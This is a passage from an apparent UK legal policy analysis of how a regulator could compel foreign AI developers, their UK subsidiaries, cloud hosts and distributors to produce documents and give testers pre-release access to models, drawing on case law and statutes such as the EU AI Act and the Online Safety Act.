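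A representative has some duties of its own under the UK GDPR. It must keep a record of the company's data processing, including the purposes, the kinds of data and who receives them, and it must supply any information the Commissioner orders from it. The Commissioner could punish it for failing in those duties. But under *Rondon*, the representative does not have to pay for, or put right, what the company has done with its data.

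### The EU's representatives for AI developers

The EU's AI Act combines a representative with a power to examine models. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The representative must have a written mandate to:

- check that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
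- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market
- give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, the information it needs to check compliance
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model

The representative must also resign if it believes the developer is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. Its role therefore goes beyond receiving documents, and a developer that wants to hide a breach may prefer to appoint its own Irish subsidiary rather than an outside firm that might report it.

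Developers of free and open-source models need a representative only if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Training DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, probably took well under that number, so DeepSeek, the developer that is hardest to find in Europe, could release a widely used model without appointing a representative there.

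Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

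Under the EU AI Act, either the developer or its representative can supply requested information, but access to a model must come from people who can legally act for the developer under its own constitution, such as its directors. The fines also fall on the developer. The EU therefore does not rely on a local representative to provide access to a model held abroad.

The EU's AI Act also leaves the problem of timing largely unsolved. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer could appoint its representative the day before launch. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, so the Commission may learn about a powerful model while it is still in training. But Article 92 was not designed to give the Commission a right to test every model before release.

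### What a representative could be made to produce

A UK statute could require the representative to hold certain documents before a developer released a model. These might include the latest safety test results, a description of the safeguards, the planned release date and the names of the people who control access. The regulator could then demand the documents from the representative in Britain, avoiding disputes over serving notices by post abroad. It could also punish the representative for losing the documents or lying about them, provided the statute stated this liability clearly enough to avoid the problem in *Rondon*.

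The representative could hand over only what the developer had given it. Specialist firms already act as data protection representatives for an annual fee. Such a firm could forward a demand for access to a new model, but it could not log a tester in. Parliament could make the developer authorise its representative to promise access, but the developer's engineers would still have to create the account. Requiring the representative to keep a copy of the weights would not make sense, because every extra copy increases the risk of theft by spies or criminals, and an office that handles post for several companies would be an easy target.

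A duty to appoint a representative also depends on the developer obeying it. OpenAI or Google could comply at trivial cost, but a company that ignores Ofcom's emails is unlikely to nominate someone to receive them. The duty still has some value against such a company, because the regulator can prove that nobody has been appointed without seeing any internal documents. But the regulator would then have to serve its complaint about the missing representative abroad, so the statute would still need a rule like section 208.

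## Addressing the UK subsidiary instead of the parent

A regulator could avoid serving a notice abroad by sending it to the developer's UK subsidiary. A UK company has to hand over its own documents wherever it keeps them. Both sides in *KBR* accepted that the SFO could make a British company produce documents it held overseas, as CMS's *The SFO's Powers of Production are not universal* explains. According to Ashurst, the German car makers also did not dispute that their British subsidiaries had to produce any document the subsidiaries could access, even one outside the UK.

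A developer's UK subsidiary may have very little of what the regulator wants. English law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person. A parent can usually control a subsidiary, because it owns the shares and can replace the directors, but the subsidiary has no such power over its parent. If the subsidiary's directors ask a parent in California for the safety tests on an unreleased model and the parent refuses, they normally have no right to insist.

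### The answer BMW's British company gave

BMW (UK) Ltd answered the CMA's notice much as KBR's British company had answered the SFO's. *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (Flaux, Coulson and Green, 2024) records that it responded for itself but told the CMA it could not "access or call for" documents held by its German parent or by other group companies abroad. Volkswagen's British company, which the CMA had raided, said the missing information was not accessible from its premises.

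The Competition Appeal Tribunal thought that addressing the notice to a British company in the group was a good solution. That company would have had to produce everything within its control, including documents abroad and those of any subsidiaries it controlled, and tell the rest of the group about the notice. It would then have complied, even if the CMA still lacked most of the evidence.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, but only because the Competition Act lets the CMA address a whole undertaking. The court treated one group company's refusal to help another as an internal matter that could not excuse the group. If an AI statute did not let the regulator address a whole undertaking, BMW UK's answer would be a good one again. The regulator would get only what the London company controlled, and the meaning of "control" would matter a great deal.

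### When a company controls a document

Most of the English law on control of documents comes from civil litigation, in which each side must disclose the relevant documents within its control. Under the current court rules, a party controls a document if it physically has it or has a right to possess, inspect or copy it. These rules don't govern regulators' notices, and Parliament could define control differently. But if an AI statute used the word without defining it, a judge would probably look to the civil cases.

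The leading case is *Lonrho v Shell* (1980), which arose from a dispute about oil supplies to Rhodesia. Lonrho wanted documents held by companies in which Shell and BP had an interest. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Out of control*, Lonrho argued that Shell and BP could get the documents by having those companies rewrite their articles of association, or internal constitutions. The House of Lords rejected this because a party had to have "a presently enforceable legal right" to see the document without anyone else's consent. Shell and BP did not even have to ask the companies for the documents. In a passage quoted by Knowles (2022) in *The Republic of Mozambique v Credit Suisse International and Others*, Lord Diplock compared them to someone whose relative has a useful document. The law doesn't oblige that person to request it, however likely the relative is to agree.

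Lonrho sought documents held lower down a corporate group. A regulator that served an access notice on a London subsidiary would be seeking material held higher up, by the parent. The regulator's position would be weaker than Lonrho's, because a subsidiary can't change its parent's constitution.

Later judges accepted that a party can have control of documents without a legal right to them. In *Ardila v ENRC* (2015), the High Court said that an existing arrangement could be enough if it gave a parent free access to its subsidiary's documents in practice, but an expectation that the subsidiary would cooperate was not. Blake Morgan reports that in *Pipia v BGEO* (2020), letters setting out the subsidiaries' consent gave the parent control of the documents the letters covered. A court can also infer an arrangement from the circumstances, such as past access, according to Goodwin (2021).

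A recent case went further on its facts. In *IPJSC v Whiteleave & Others*, the Russian aluminium company Rusal was suing Vladimir Potanin, the chief executive of the mining company Norilsk Nickel. Cooper (2026), sitting as a deputy High Court judge, ordered Potanin to search for documents held by Norilsk Nickel and eleven of its subsidiaries. Potanin had a right under Russian law to see Norilsk Nickel's own documents, but no legal right to see the subsidiaries'. Cooper found that he controlled the subsidiaries' documents in practice. The group ran as one business, and the parent's staff could open many of the subsidiaries' files on shared computer systems. A former financial controller knew of no occasion when a subsidiary had refused Potanin a document.

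AI developers also use shared systems, so a regulator would want to rely on this decision. But the comparison is limited, because Potanin ran the group and its subsidiaries did what they were told. The head of a London research team may be able to open thousands of the parent's files but can't give the parent orders.

*Unilever v Gillette UK* (1988) is closer to an AI laboratory's position. According to Cooper, Gillette's British company had a contractual right to demand documents from an American company, but only for developing, making and selling certain products. Using the documents for anything else would have broken the contract's confidentiality terms. The court refused to order disclosure.

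A staff login usually has similar limits. The parent provides it for a particular job and can cancel it in seconds. The login shows that someone in London can open a file today, but not that the London company has a right to the file or may show it to the government. The company has a weaker case for denying control once an employee has saved a copy on the company's computers, because physical possession counts as control regardless of who owns the document.

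The London company also couldn't avoid a notice by leaving work documents in its employees' private accounts. Knowles cites a 2013 ruling that a company was entitled to inspect business emails on its former chief executive's personal computer. An employer's right to an employee's work documents doesn't depend on a special clause in the contract.

### What four kinds of London office could produce

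If the London office is a branch, it has no separate legal personality. A notice addressed to it is a notice to the parent, so the question is again whether the regulator's power reaches documents abroad. The table applies where the office is a separate UK company and the statute covers only what that company controls.

| UK affiliate | What a notice could probably obtain | What it probably could not |
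|---|---|---|
| Sales office | Customer contracts it holds, sales figures, launch plans and product briefings | The parent's internal test results, or access to an unreleased model |
| Policy office | Correspondence with ministers and AISI, briefing papers, and draft safety reports sent to it for comment | The data behind those reports, or access to the model |
| Research team with access to unreleased models | Its own test results, code and notes, and explanations of them | Other teams' work, or a login for outside testers if the parent objects |
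| Company that trains models itself | Test results, training records and access to the models it controls | Models and records controlled by other companies in the group |

The sales and policy offices cannot give a tester access to a model, but their files may show when the parent plans to launch one and which company will supply it to British customers. Policy staff who brief ministers need some warning of upcoming launches. If a regulator asked early enough, it could use this information to decide where to send its next notice.

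The research team is the hardest case. Suppose eight researchers in London are testing an unreleased model that runs on computers in Virginia. Their employer would have to hand over the results it holds. If an AI regulator could also make recipients create information, as Ofcom can, it could send the researchers questions to put to the model, and the government would see the answers without needing its own login.

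The parent might reply that, as in the Gillette case, it had given the researchers access only for their own project. Parliament could override that restriction in UK law and forbid the London company to give up its access after receiving a notice. But an administrator in California could close the accounts, and researchers who found a way back in might break American law on unauthorised computer access. In civil cases, English judges weigh a real risk of prosecution abroad against the importance of the evidence, and Cooper notes that the party resisting disclosure must prove the risk. An AI regulator would probably have to consider the same risk before insisting on compliance.

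A UK company that trains its own models has much weaker grounds for refusing a notice. If it rents the computers under its own contract and decides who may use the model, it can give testers access even though the machines are abroad. A notice based on control would depend on whether the company could give that access, whereas Getty's abandoned claim against Stability AI depended on where the training took place.

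Google DeepMind falls between a research team and an independent developer. Gemini staff at its UK company may need working copies of the weights. If the company holds those copies on its own systems, it can still have control of them even though it sells research services to the rest of Alphabet. If the weights stay on systems run by the American parent, which decides who can open them, the UK company's position is closer to that of the eight researchers. The regulator would need to see the group's internal contracts and access permissions to know which arrangement applies.

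### Treating the group's material as the subsidiary's

Parliament could change these results by deeming a UK subsidiary to control everything its group holds. The subsidiary could then no longer object that the documents belonged to somebody else. The Court of Appeal's ruling already has roughly this effect in competition law. Such a rule would also reduce a developer's incentive to keep its most worrying test results away from the subsidiary.

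Deemed control would work better for documents than for access to a model. The parent can easily email a report to London, and may do so to spare its subsidiary a fine. Giving testers a version of the model without its trained refusals takes more work and carries more risk, so the parent has a stronger reason to refuse. If it does, the regulator can punish the subsidiary under the statute but still won't have access to the model.

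A milder rule would require the subsidiary to ask its parent for the documents. Under *Lonrho* a litigant has no duty to request documents it doesn't control, although A&O Shearman warns that a court may think worse of a parent that fails to make "sensible requests". A statute could make such requests a duty, using a 2020 court order as a model. According to Knowles, the judge ordered Cheshire West and Chester council to request work documents from an employee, use its best endeavours to get them, and then file a witness statement attaching the request and any reply.

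An AI regulator could likewise require a London subsidiary to send the notice to the people who control the model, ask them to comply, and report their answer by a fixed date. Sometimes the parent would agree, since refusing in writing is more awkward than staying silent. If it refused, the regulator would know within days who had made the decision and what reasons they gave, and could use this information in any legal case against the parent.

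### Making the subsidiary liable for the parent

A schedule to the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out when one group company is liable for another. It applies to Ofcom's final decisions that a provider has broken the rules and to its penalty notices, but not to the original demand for information. Once Ofcom has grounds to act against the provider of a regulated service, it can also address the decision or penalty notice to another company in the group. Both companies are then fully liable, so Ofcom can require either one to comply or to pay the whole penalty.

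Under the schedule, parents are easier to hold liable than subsidiaries. Ofcom can generally make a parent liable for its subsidiary's failure, unless the parent shows that it holds a majority of the votes but has no real control. A subsidiary is liable for its parent's failure only if its own acts or omissions contributed to it, and the same condition applies to a sister company. Ofcom must also give each company a chance to argue that joint liability would be inappropriate.

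Suppose an American parent runs a chatbot that the Act covers and ignores Ofcom's questions about it. If its London subsidiary only sells subscriptions, Ofcom probably could not make the subsidiary pay a penalty, because it did nothing to cause the failure. The result might be different if the subsidiary had received the questions and not passed them on, or had withheld some of the answers.

An AI statute could drop the condition and make every UK subsidiary liable for its parent's refusal. The regulator could then pursue the subsidiary in an English court, but it might recover little. A subsidiary that only does research for its parent may have few assets beyond laptops and a lease, while the group's British revenue goes to companies in Dublin or California.

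### Naming a manager in London

Parliament could also put pressure on individual managers, as it did in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. When Ofcom sends an information notice to a company that provides a regulated service, section 103 allows it to require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure compliance. If the company then commits the offence of ignoring the notice, and the named manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager also commits an offence and can be fined. Managers who fail to take such steps when the company knowingly gives false information, or destroys evidence to keep it from Ofcom, risk up to two years in prison.

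The managers can defend themselves by showing that they didn't know the company had named them or, where the company ignored the notice, that they had started the job too recently to do anything about it. The company chooses whom to name, and the Act doesn't require that person to live in Britain. A developer could name someone in San Francisco, whom a British prosecutor would struggle to bring to court.

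An AI statute could require a developer to have a manager who lives in the UK, but that manager may have no authority over the model. Even an officer of the American parent, as Anthropic's Pip White appears to be, may be unable to order anyone to give testers access to an unreleased model. The rule would be more effective if it also required the developer to give its UK manager written authority to grant access. The parent could still withdraw that authority, but doing so would break the law.

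Critics attacked the managers' offence before Parliament passed it. Fountain Court's *The Online Safety Bill* (2023) called the approach unconventional and asked whether Britain would become the riskiest place in the world to be a compliance officer. *The proposal to expand criminal liability for social media managers* (Rowe, 2023) opposed going further by prosecuting managers whose companies failed to protect children, citing human rights and practical concerns. The head of a UK sales office would have a much stronger objection to being prosecuted over a model that only engineers in California can access, since a manager in a social media company can at least influence how the service treats children.

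### Punishing people for what they cannot do

This complaint is weaker when the regulator fines a company. If the parent owns all of the London company, a fine reduces the value of the parent's shares, so the cost falls largely on the group that refused. If the fine made the company insolvent, outside creditors could lose money and staff could lose their jobs. But fining a solvent subsidiary for its owner's decision is much less unjust than giving a manager a criminal record for it.

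Parliament usually deals with the problem by allowing an excuse, as it did for the CMA's notices. Section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also gives a company a defence if it could not reasonably have complied in time and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply.

If a subsidiary could be excused whenever its parent refused to comply, the parent could defeat any notice addressed to the subsidiary by refusing. The Court of Appeal rejected that excuse for cartels. For AI, Parliament could allow it only if the subsidiary had passed on the notice promptly, asked someone with the power to agree, given the regulator the reply, and produced everything it held itself. A subsidiary that did all this would escape punishment, and the regulator would have to pursue the parent.

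### Whether developers would leave London

Heavy liability for UK subsidiaries would discourage developers from having them, as would a connected-person rule that started from UK companies. Closing a London laboratory is expensive, though, and a developer that came to the UK to hire researchers may not leave over a duty to hand over documents. It could instead keep the office, which would be cheaper than closing it, and cut off its access to unreleased models. The researchers would then work on older models, and the regulator's notices would yield less information. AISI might also lose informal contact with people who know the newest systems.

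It is hard to predict how far this would go, but it would probably depend on which rule Parliament chose. A duty to ask the parent and report its answer would be a very small burden unless the parent has something to hide, but unlimited liability for the parent's refusal could be a heavy one.

As with connected persons, Parliament could remove most of this incentive by basing the main duty on sales in Britain instead of staff there. A London laboratory would still have to produce its own documents, so a developer might keep some sensitive work out of London. But it would gain less by doing so, because the parent would have to provide the same information anyway.

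A duty based on sales would not cover a developer that had researchers in London but no customers in Britain. The statute would therefore also need to let the regulator demand whatever those researchers held, including the results of their own tests.

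## Addressing the cloud host

A developer's London office may have no access to the model its parent is about to release, but a regulator could instead address the owner of the computers that hold it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is often a cloud host. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have offices, data centres and large customers in Britain, so a regulator could find them easily and would have considerable leverage over them. Developers that run their own machines, such as Google and Meta, often have no separate host to address.

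### What the host can see and do

A host may rent out machines for training, store weights, or run a finished model for customers. One company can do all three, but each job lets it see different things about the model.

Amazon built a huge cluster of machines in Indiana for Anthropic, and Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing at a site in Abilene, Texas. A host that rents out machines for training knows who the customer is, where the machines are, how many chips the customer is renting, and for how long. It can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and the length of the rental. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 calculations a second, and they average 40% of that speed. The total is about 3 × 10^26 calculations, or thirty times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The host would know every figure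 except the 40%, which it would have to guess.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments should get this kind of information from hosts. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American hosts report foreign customers who trained certain large models. But a bill for 100,000 chips doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model or ten smaller ones, or used the chips half the time to answer its own users' questions.

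The host usually can't look inside the machines to find out. According to Amazon's documentation, its Nitro servers give staff no way to log in or read the memory of a customer's machines, and Amazon includes a version of that promise in its service terms. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Microsoft and Google sell "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted in memory while a machine works on it. The host could still switch the machines off, but that would not help anyone test the model.

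Whether a host can read the weights it stores depends on who controls the encryption keys. By default the host manages the keys and could decrypt the files if a court forced it to. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also let customers control keys held in tamper-resistant hardware in the host's data centres. The customer decides who may use the key and can withdraw anyone's permission, including the host's. In the strictest arrangements, the customer encrypts the files before uploading them or keeps the key on its own premises, so the host has only data it cannot read. Developers don't publish their settings, but a company with a model worth billions is unlikely to accept the default. Even with decrypted weights, testers would still need suitable machines and the developer's software to run the model.

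The host has most control when it runs a finished model for customers, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. According to Amazon's documentation, the developer delivers a model and Amazon copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team operates and the developer cannot enter. Microsoft describes a similar separation for the OpenAI models it sells, and Google offers other companies' models as a managed service. However, the company selling a model does not always run it. When Microsoft began selling Anthropic's Claude in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

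New Claude models have often appeared on Bedrock the day Anthropic released them, so Amazon presumably receives them shortly beforehand. Amazon might then be technically able to let a tester query an unreleased model. Amazon probably wouldn't have the version without trained refusals, because Anthropic has no reason to supply it for sale. After the launch, AISI could simply open a Bedrock account.

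| What the host does | What it can see | Who controls the keys | Could it let testers use an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out machines for training | Customer, location, chips, hours and power use | The developer, for data it encrypts itself | Almost certainly not |
| Stores weights | Size and location of the files, and when someone opens them | The host by default, or the developer if it prefers | Only if the host can decrypt the files and has the software to run them |
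| Runs a finished model for customers | Customer accounts, volume of use and sometimes the questions | Usually the host, for the copy it operates | Perhaps, between delivery and launch |

### A third party with somebody else's secrets

Standard cloud contracts let the host look at or disclose a customer's material only to provide the service or obey the law. Amazon's customer agreement allows disclosure under a binding government order, but requires Amazon to warn the customer first unless the law prevents it. Microsoft and Google offer similar terms. Large developers negotiate their own contracts, which are confidential and may be stricter.

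In English law, a compulsory demand under a statute overrides a duty of confidence, so a host's contract with its customer would not excuse it from complying with a British notice that validly bound it. But if American law governs the contract, an American court could decide that the notice was not a binding order for material in Virginia, and the host could then owe the customer damages for complying.

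*Mackinnon v Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette* (1986) shows how an English court treats a third party in this position. The claimant was suing over an alleged international fraud and wanted the New York records of Citibank, an American bank with a London office, on a Bahamian company that he said had taken part. Nobody accused Citibank of wrongdoing. The judge, Hoffmann, held that an English court should not, "save in exceptional circumstances", make a foreigner who is not a party to the case produce documents held abroad about business done abroad.

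Hoffmann thought this mattered especially for banks, because their records are also about their customers, to whom they owe a duty of confidence under the law of the country where the account is kept. If every country where a bank had a branch could demand records from its branches elsewhere, banks would have to obey whichever government pressed them hardest. The claimant could also have asked the American courts for help. A few years earlier, in *R v Grossman*, the Court of Appeal had refused to make even a British bank, Barclays, produce records from its Isle of Man branch through its London head office.

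A cloud host is in much the same position as Citibank in *Mackinnon*. It does business in London and has done nothing wrong, and the regulator wants a customer's secrets that the host keeps in another country. But *Mackinnon* concerned a court's discretion in a private lawsuit, and Parliament can override that decision with clear words. If an AI statute copied the test in section 44B of the Competition Act, which includes anyone who carries on business in the UK, it would cover all the large hosts. *Mackinnon* also doesn't protect a host's records of what customers do in its British data centres. A judge might also distinguish a customer's files from the host's own invoices, although Hoffmann's concern about confidentiality applies to both.

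The law of the host's home country may also restrict what it can disclose. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids American hosts to disclose the contents of customers' stored communications and files, including to a foreign government, unless the customer consents or another exception applies. A host may give a foreign authority other records, such as a customer's name and hours of use. American courts have not settled whether model weights count as protected contents, but a host's lawyers would probably assume they do. American hosts are therefore much freer to describe a customer's computing than to hand over the model.

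### Critical third parties

Britain's financial regulators already have strong powers over the largest hosts. A chapter added to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party, but only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) expected each decision to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, which is far too long for a regulator that has just heard about a model due out in June.

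The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) names the companies as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. MPs on the Treasury Committee had wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

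The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* confirms that designated suppliers may be outside the UK, and the Microsoft and Amazon companies are Irish and Luxembourgish respectively. Under the FCA's *CTPS 11.1 Address for service*, each designated supplier must give the regulators a UK address for receiving documents. A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* notes that the regulators dropped their earlier plan to require a law firm or similar body at that address. Regulators can use the UK address without having to argue about whether documents can be served by email or by post abroad.

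On paper, the regulators' powers look almost sufficient for model testing. Section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets them direct a designated supplier to do "anything specified in the direction". They can demand information from the supplier and connected persons, and FCA guidance confirms that they can require an expert's report from other companies in the supplier's group. The group definition has some odd results, such as connecting Google DeepMind with Google Cloud EMEA because both belong to Alphabet. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably connected OpenAI with Microsoft's Irish company too.

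But as under section 165, the regulators can demand only information they reasonably need for their functions, and they can give directions only to advance their own objectives, such as financial stability. The government has said oversight covers the systemic services a supplier provides to the financial sector, not its wider business. The FCA could ask Microsoft how British banks would keep working if a data centre failed, but not about the capabilities of a model that OpenAI was training on Microsoft's machines.

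If the Treasury designated a developer directly, the regulators could ask about a new model before it replaced the one in the banks' fraud checks, but only about how the change might affect the banks.

The sanctions are also awkward to use against a host. The regulators can publicly censure a designated supplier, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the chapter itself provides for no fines. They may impose a ban only if it will not threaten financial stability. Amazon has little reason to fear a ban, because cutting banks off from its services would cause the kind of disruption the regime exists to prevent.

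### Data centres and cloud services under cyber security law

The NIS Regulations already impose security duties on cloud services, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The Bill is not yet law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records two days of Lords committee debate in September 2026, and in *Expert commentary what the cyber security resilience bill means for organisations today* (2026), NCC Group expected the Bill to become law in early 2027. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes the amendment as targeting AI companies themselves, wherever they are.

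Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the new categories cover anyone who provides the relevant services in the UK, so a host can be covered even if it is established abroad. Data centres qualify if they can supply at least 1 megawatt of power to their computers, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. The 100,000 chips in the example above would need well over 100 megawatts, so any frontier training site in Britain would meet both thresholds. A developer that built its own site here would itself be the regulated operator.

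However, few frontier models are likely to be trained in Britain. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's total capacity at about 2 gigawatts and cites an estimate that powering a data centre costs four times as much as in the United States. It also describes "co-location" centres, whose operators rent out space to customers. A co-location operator may know even less than a cloud host, since it sees a tenant's power use but may have no role in running the tenant's computers.

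The Bill's power to demand information would solve several of the problems that defeated the SFO in *KBR*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) set out how it would work:

- A regulator could send a notice to any company it regulates, or to anyone else likely to have the information.
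- The recipient could be outside the UK, and so could the information.
- A notice could make the recipient generate, obtain or keep information that it would not otherwise have had.
- The regulator could fine a recipient that failed to comply.

The most serious breaches of the regulations would carry fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company the size of Microsoft would take that far more seriously than the £30,000 fine the CMA imposed on BMW.

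But the regulator could still ask only about the security of computer systems. It could ask a host how well it protects the servers that store a customer's weights, and might learn from the answers that a new model existed and where it was. The regulator would struggle, though, to justify a demand to use the model.

The Bill would also let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies when national security is at risk. According to a transcript published by Westminster Brief, the minister who introduced the Bill in the Lords gave the example of ordering a company to take technical steps to remove an intruder from its network. The government designed the power for cyber threats to essential services. A minister worried about a dangerous model might try to use it to order a host to give AISI access, but a court could well decide that the power did not cover routine testing of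 a customer's product.

Some foreign operators of essential services must nominate a person in the UK under the NIS Regulations, as foreign cloud services must. The text reproduced in Prighter's *Nomination by an OES of a person to act on its behalf* requires that person to have "authority to act on their behalf", including by accepting documents. But a host could not give its nominee more access to a customer's model than the host itself had.

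### Surveillance notices and Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and other surveillance, expressly allows some notices to be served abroad. A "technical capability notice" requires a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help the authorities carry out later warrants. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include many cloud companies. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator must keep it secret. An amending Act in 2024 added a power to require operators to tell ministers in advance about technical changes that could affect the authorities' access. This requirement resembles a duty to warn the government about a new AI model, but it concerns access to communications.

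Such a notice would be of little use for testing, even against a host with many British customers. It can require an operator to remove encryption only if the operator or someone acting for it applied that encryption. If Anthropic encrypts its weights and keeps the key, a notice to Amazon could not require Amazon to remove that encryption. Any capability the notice requires must also serve the Act's warrants and authorisations, which are for purposes such as national security and serious crime. An intelligence agency might conceivably get a warrant to copy material from a foreign developer's computers, but that would be espionage against a company in an allied country, and AISI would find it hard to ask the company's engineers for help afterwards.

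The dispute with Apple shows how an American company may react. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly served Apple with a notice demanding access to backups protected by its strongest encryption, for which only users hold the keys. Apple stopped offering that protection in Britain in February rather than build a way in, and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the basic details of the case secret. The US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data.

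A developer could respond similarly to a host notice by leaving Britain out of a launch. Apple's experience also suggests that a notice seen in Washington as an attack on American customers can become a dispute between governments within weeks. A demand for the weights of an American company's unreleased model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a demand for British users' backups.

### Why the data access agreement does not help

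An agreement between the UK and the United States lets investigators in each country demand data directly from hosts in the other. It was made under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, and came into force in October 2022. A British police force investigating a murder can use it to get a suspect's messages from an American company without going through mutual legal assistance, which can take many months. The agreement removes the American legal barrier to disclosure, but the duty to comply comes from British law. The agreement covers companies that store or process data for the public, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

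A request to test a model would fail almost every other condition. An order must concern the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of serious crime, generally meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It must also identify a specific target, such as a person or an account. Training a powerful model is not a crime in Britain, and an access notice would be most useful before anybody had misused the model.

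British orders also cannot target American citizens, people located in the United States or companies incorporated there. This would rule out an order aimed at Anthropic's or OpenAI's own cloud account, even if British police suspected the company of a crime. The CLOUD Act bars agreements like this one from requiring hosts to be able to decrypt data.

The CLOUD Act is better known for letting American authorities demand data that an American host stores in other countries. That part of the Act gives Britain no powers. With an appropriate warrant, the US government might therefore be able to obtain weights from an American host's data centre in Slough while a British regulator could not.

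Parliament could not remove these limits alone, because they are in a treaty and in American law. The British and American governments could negotiate a separate agreement for model testing. Its most useful term would probably be American consent to notices addressed to developers, who can create a login for testers without asking a host to break anyone's encryption.

### How a regulator could use a notice to a host

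A host notice would be most useful for finding out which developers to question and when. Suppose a statute required every host doing business in Britain to report any customer, anywhere, that used more than a set amount of computing over three months. The host could take the customer's name, the location of the machines and the dates from its billing records. The regulator would then know that a developer with British users had probably finished a very large training run in March, and could ask it in April what it had trained and when it planned to release the model.

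The regulator could also check a developer's answers against the host's. If a developer said it had no new model in training while its host reported 100,000 chips running day and night, the regulator would have good reason to investigate further. The developer might still be telling the truth, since it could be using the chips to serve customers or run experiments. A notice could require the host to keep records that it would otherwise delete, or forbid it to warn the developer, although secrecy would be hard to justify for a routine inquiry.

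Requiring hosts to report on every customer would strengthen the objection from *Mackinnon*, because most customers would have no connection with Britain. A German company training a weather model in Frankfurt would reasonably ask why the UK government needed to know. Parliament could limit the duty to reporting on developers that already supplied services in the UK, but hosts would then have to find out which customers did.

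Developers could also avoid the duty by splitting their training between several hosts, with each part below the threshold, or by using a host with no British business. Developers that own their data centres would not appear in the reports unless the statute made them report on themselves. Moving a training programme is slow and expensive, though, so a duty to report only the amount of computing might not drive many developers away.

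The regulator would still need the developer's help to run the test. A host that had already received a finished model for sale might be able to let the regulator run ordinary queries a few days before release, if the statute overrode the host's contract and American law did not prevent it. For weeks of testing on a version without refusals, the developer would have to set up the access. Threatening the host with a fine would not change this, because the host cannot decrypt weights without the key.

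## Addressing UK distributors and business customers

A developer can keep its encryption keys from a cloud host, but it still needs customers. Some customers buy through a distributor, meaning anyone who makes another company's model available in the UK, such as a cloud marketplace or an app store. Others are businesses that use the model in their own work, such as a bank that answers emails with it. Many distributors and business customers have offices and assets in the UK, so a regulator can locate and fine them.

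Parliament could empower a regulator to send UK distributors and business customers notices demanding whatever they know about a model. It could also forbid them to sell or use a frontier model until its developer had let AISI test it, so a developer that refused would lose British sales. A distributor could obey that rule without access to the unreleased model, because it would only have to check that the developer had cooperated.

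### The Responsible Person for medical devices

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 already require a foreign manufacturer to appoint a UK Responsible Person before it puts a device on the market in Great Britain. The Responsible Person can be an importer, a distributor or a specialist consultancy. It registers the device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), checks that the manufacturer has drawn up the technical documents, and keeps a copy for the agency to inspect.

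Under the regulations, a Responsible Person who has samples of a device, or access to it, must provide them when the MHRA asks. One who has neither must still pass the request to the manufacturer and tell the MHRA whether the manufacturer intends to comply. If the manufacturer breaks its own obligations, the Responsible Person must end the relationship and report the termination. The manufacturer then needs a new Responsible Person before it can lawfully put more devices on the British market.

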